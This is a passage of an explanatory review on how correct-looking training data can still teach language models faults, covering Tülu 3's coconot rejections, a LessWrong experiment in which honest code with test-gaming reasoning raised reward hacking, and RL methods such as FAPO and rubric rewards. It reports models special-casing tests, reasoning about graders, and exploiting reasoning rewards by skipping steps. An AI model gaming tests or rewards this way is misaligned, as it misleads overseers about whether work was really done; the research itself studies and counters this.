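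5. The search repeats, choosing attributes with more weight more often.

The researchers collected 75 prompts for each model and fault. Among the commercial models, the share of prompts that led to wrongful contradiction ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 52% for Haiku 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often ordinary users see the fault. But the faults were repeatable. When the researchers reworded the best prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version, the average failure rate for most faults was still in the tens of percent.

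The companies do not publish these models' training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Their second tool, TURF, describes each of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 SFT prompts and responses with ten short attributes. Given a faulty response, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each kind of prompt occurs with them.

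When a prompt uses formal words, Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for. Of the 1,000 matched training prompts, 831 also used formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Some of the faults they traced came from plainly bad responses. One training prompt asked how to interest a child in reading, and the response was a short story rather than advice. A careful reader would remove this kind of label noise.

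Tülu 3's training data includes extraction tasks that have a distinctive layout and ask for answers like "YES" or "No". Short responses suit those tasks. But when Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The layout hardly affected another model, Qwen2.

A correct response that relies on running code may also be a bad example for a model that cannot run it. In one mathematics dataset, 65% of the responses use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it uses the library, it sometimes invents the output. Formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, appear in 23% of this dataset's prompts but only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics datasets. Adding LaTeX to other problems increased Tülu 3's use of the library by 50% and lowered its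 accuracy.

### Learning to reject true claims

The clearest case of harm from correct responses comes from coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach Tülu 3 to push back against users. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response says that he did not. After training, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

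The response about Watt is entirely correct. But the shortcut "reject any question of the form 'When did X invent Y?'" fits all 250 examples as well as checking the facts does. They are therefore all consistent examples, while questions about real inventions would be conflicting ones.

Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of examples that reject false claims and examples that accept true ones. Removing rejections or adding acceptances made the models less likely to reject true claims. Every model still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so these changes reduced the harm while keeping most of the intended behaviour.

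This harm belongs to the set of examples and not to any one of them. Suppose a learner ignores the facts and rejects questions of this form as often as its training examples do. With f examples of false claims and t of true ones, its rejection rate is

$$r=\frac{f}{f+t}$$

With 250 false claims and no true ones, the learner rejects everything. Removing any single example leaves the rejection rate at 100%, so each example does no harm by itself. We can see the harm only by removing all 250 or adding enough true claims. With 250 of each kind, the learner would reject half of all questions whatever the facts, and its loss on the choice between accepting and rejecting would be log 2 on every example. A model could then reduce its loss by using what it knows about inventions.

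Checking facts, or dropping examples with a high final loss, would not find these examples. Neither would leaving out one example at a time.

When the researchers excluded the rest of coconot and again varied the number of invention examples, the models had a lower background rate of rejecting true claims. How much harm the 250 examples do may therefore depend on thousands of other examples with different wording. The scores in the bad-advice experiments could not show such interactions either.

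Murray and colleagues ran a more precise test using a harmless pattern in Tülu 3, which often ends its solution to a two-part mathematics problem with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and 93% of the responses to such prompts include the phrase. The researchers trained models on mixtures of the original responses and copies without the phrase. The models never used the phrase when no training response contained it, and otherwise how often they used it depended on the mixture. Editing responses this way removes the unwanted pattern but keeps the solutions.

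The researchers tracked three of these patterns through later preference training and reinforcement learning. The patterns sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, but generally did not disappear. They also appeared in all three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

The model did reject true inventions less often when the question followed an earlier exchange of any kind, even one made up of ten more rejections. It seems to have associated rejection with a question of this form appearing on its own.

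The coconot experiment is good evidence that correct labels can cause harm, because the responses were correct and the researchers varied how many the model saw. But it covers only one form of question, and the retrained models did not go through the full course of reinforcement learning.

### Honest code with suspect reasoning

A response can also reach an acceptable answer through reasoning that developers would not want to encourage. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in August, describes an experiment with such responses. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

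They used coding problems whose prompts included several tests, one of them wrong. An honest solution would fail the wrong test, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The procedure had three steps:

1. Ask GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the problems under a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if that required special cases.
2. Remove the solutions that contain special cases.
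3. Train the model on the remaining responses, including their reasoning, without that system prompt.

Under the system prompt, 28% of the solutions were hacks. The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem and chose an honest one where they could. The final dataset had 146 examples, all with honest code.

They then tested the model on new problems of the same kind, and it hacked significantly more often than before training. A model trained on the same responses with the system prompt left in place hacked less often than before training. Both models were trained on the same honest code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference.

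The reasoning in the responses probably explains this. Half of the 146 responses mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the tests gave the wrong result for the largest of three numbers. The reasoning included a plan to return the first number in certain cases to pass the tests, but the code returned the largest. A check of the code would accept this response, but SFT would also train the model to reproduce the plan.

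When the system prompt stays in place, it accounts for this talk about tests. Without it, the model learns to bring up the tests unprompted. If R means that the reasoning mentions the tests, the overall rate of hacking is

$$P(\text{hack})=P(R)\,P(\text{hack}\mid R)+P(\text{not }R)\,P(\text{hack}\mid\text{not }R)$$

Training on honest code should lower both conditional probabilities, but P(R) can rise enough to outweigh this. It can also fall, if the model already talks about tests more often than the training examples do. These made-up figures show both cases:

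| Model | Mentions tests | Hacks after mentioning them | Hacks otherwise | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom hacks, before training | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Seldom hacks, after training | 50% | 40% | 3% | 21.5% |
| Often hacks, before training | 90% | 80% | 5% | 72.5% |
| Often hacks, after training | 50% | 53% | 3% | 28% |

The results on other models follow this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's responses without the system prompt made GPT-4o hack more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more often than after training with the system prompt left in.

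ariana_azarbal and colleagues ran this comparison to test another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up its traits through details that have no visible connection with those traits. This seems to work best when the two models share the same origin. The effect also appeared in models other than GPT-4o-mini, which had produced the data, so the researchers conclude that it was not purely subliminal. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

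### The debate about the experiment

Some readers of the post doubted that the dataset was free of hacks, since a language model had judged the solutions. The researchers replied that they had read many of the 146 responses themselves and had searched for words such as "incorrect" and "test". They found and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and they published the data. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Missed hacks are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

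A more serious gap is the lack of a control trained only on the code. If hacking still rose without the reasoning, something in the programs would have to be responsible, whereas no rise would point to the reasoning. Several commenters asked for this test, and the researchers agreed that it would be valuable.

Another commenter suggested that the filter had selected unusual problems. If it removed those where hacking comes naturally, the remaining responses might mostly discuss hacking on problems where it was hard. The researchers pointed out that they had already chosen one honest response from ten for each problem, which should reduce this selection bias. They also predicted, but did not show, that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

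The post reports that training on honest responses without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training only on hacks. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the system prompt. A model trained that way may learn to hack when told to and be less likely to hack otherwise.

The "perfect labels" in the title are the final programs. In SFT, the reasoning is also part of the label, and perhaps a third of these responses contained reasoning that a developer would reject. The experiment is therefore good evidence that checking final answers can miss harmful training data, but weaker evidence that an example can do harm when its whole label is correct. The coconot experiment tests that second claim more directly.

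Reliable outcome labels can still work well in other settings. *Steering RL Training* tested ways to stop reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Penalising hacks or excluding them from training succeeded when the monitor that flagged them was always right. The resulting models did at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. The outcome may differ because these methods do not collect responses under a prompt that encourages hacking and then remove the prompt.

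The researchers think their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack, but they are concerned that other kinds of training could also make a model reason more about hacking. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader wants, without any special prompting. This shows that such reasoning occurs in practice, but not that rewarding honest answers caused it.

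### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training examples, and a checker determines which to encourage. Some older methods, such as STaR, do this through SFT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises STaR as keeping the reasoning that led to a successful answer and training on it. The checker may be wrong, as with the faulty tests for coding agents that pass-rate filters leave in place. But even a checker that is always right about final answers will reward a lucky guess.

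*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which leaves the correct answer, 1/4. Crossing out both threes in 13/34 also leaves 1/4, which is wrong. Rewarding the model for its answer to 16/64 therefore encourages a method that fails on other fractions.

Such solutions are common. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a language model to check the responses of three other models for logically invalid steps. It flagged at least one such step in 20–40% of the responses with right final answers. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for right answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with faulty reasoning stayed at about 30%.

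The rewards may still have encouraged good reasoning. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60% and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning stays at 30%, sound solutions rise from 21% of all responses to 42%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning on the training problems, though its theory does not guarantee this for new ones. Sound reasoning has an advantage if it leads to the right answer more often than guessing does, but a lucky guess still gets the full reward. The title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states the opposing concern.

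Ding and colleagues tested the harm by giving faulty solutions the same negative reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose more slowly at first than with ordinary rewards, but ended higher. They conclude that faulty solutions help a model while it can seldom solve a problem properly, but hinder it later.

Their method, FAPO, therefore gives a reward of 1 to a sound solution, 0 to a faulty one with the right answer and −1 to a wrong answer. As in the coding-agent experiments, the training method is GRPO. It subtracts a group's average reward from the reward for each attempt and divides by the standard deviation. A positive result makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Here are two groups of eight attempts, each with two faulty solutions:

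| Group | Reward | Sound solution | Faulty solution, right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 4 wrong | Answer only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 sound, 4 wrong | FAPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 sound, 2 wrong | Answer only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 sound, 2 wrong | FAPO | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

FAPO slightly encourages a faulty solution in the first group and discourages the same kind of solution in the second. It switches from encouraging to discouraging once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. The value of a faulty solution therefore depends on the examples around it, as it did for the consistent examples in the two-feature classifier.

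FAPO improved accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics questions and one set of science questions, and reduced the share of faulty solutions. It did not need longer responses and added less than 20% to training time. The gains support the idea that rewarding faulty solutions does harm, but FAPO also gives the model being trained extra information, because a separate model trained on a stronger model's judgements decides which solutions are faulty. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen right answers would show how much of the gain depends on those judgements.

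### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for right answers with a score for the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model learned to use the schemes to give marks from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward. The table shows the share of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, followed by counts of several kinds of faulty solution with a right answer:

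| Measure | Reward for the answer | Reward for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Right answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Sudden jumps to the right result | 175 | 50 |
| Operations used without checking that they were valid | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The researchers call the sudden jumps "miracle steps" and suspect that the model memorised some answers. When they made the answer-trained model respond without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other kinds of fault. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

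Gemini also judged whether the final solutions were sound, and its judgements could favour a model trained on Gemini's marking schemes. Mang and colleagues compared these judgements with those of human experts and found no such bias. The rise in right answers, from 57.9% to 83.9%, does not depend on judging the reasoning.

It is less clear whether withholding rewards from faulty solutions caused the improvement, because the new score can also give partial credit to a good attempt with a wrong answer, which gives the model more information about every response. The last row of the table shows that some reasoning errors are minor. These minor errors became more common as solutions became more detailed, even as overall results improved.

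A more direct test is to choose among responses with right answers, as the gradient-fingerprint experiment did. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a model that scores reasoning to select four responses per problem for training. As the number of candidates rose from 4 to 16, average accuracy on five benchmarks first improved and then declined. When the scores affected only the choice among right answers, the decline came later, after 12 candidates. Stricter selection with an imperfect scoring model can therefore reverse the earlier gains in accuracy.

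Models can also learn to exploit rewards for reasoning. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to skip the steps it was not confident about. Accuracy improved early in training and then stalled, and the solutions had more of the unexplained jumps the researchers wanted to prevent.

Formal logic allows stricter checks. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards the final answer separately from the proofs in each line of reasoning, so a right answer alone does not earn the reward for a valid proof. It still does not independently verify every step the model writes in ordinary language.
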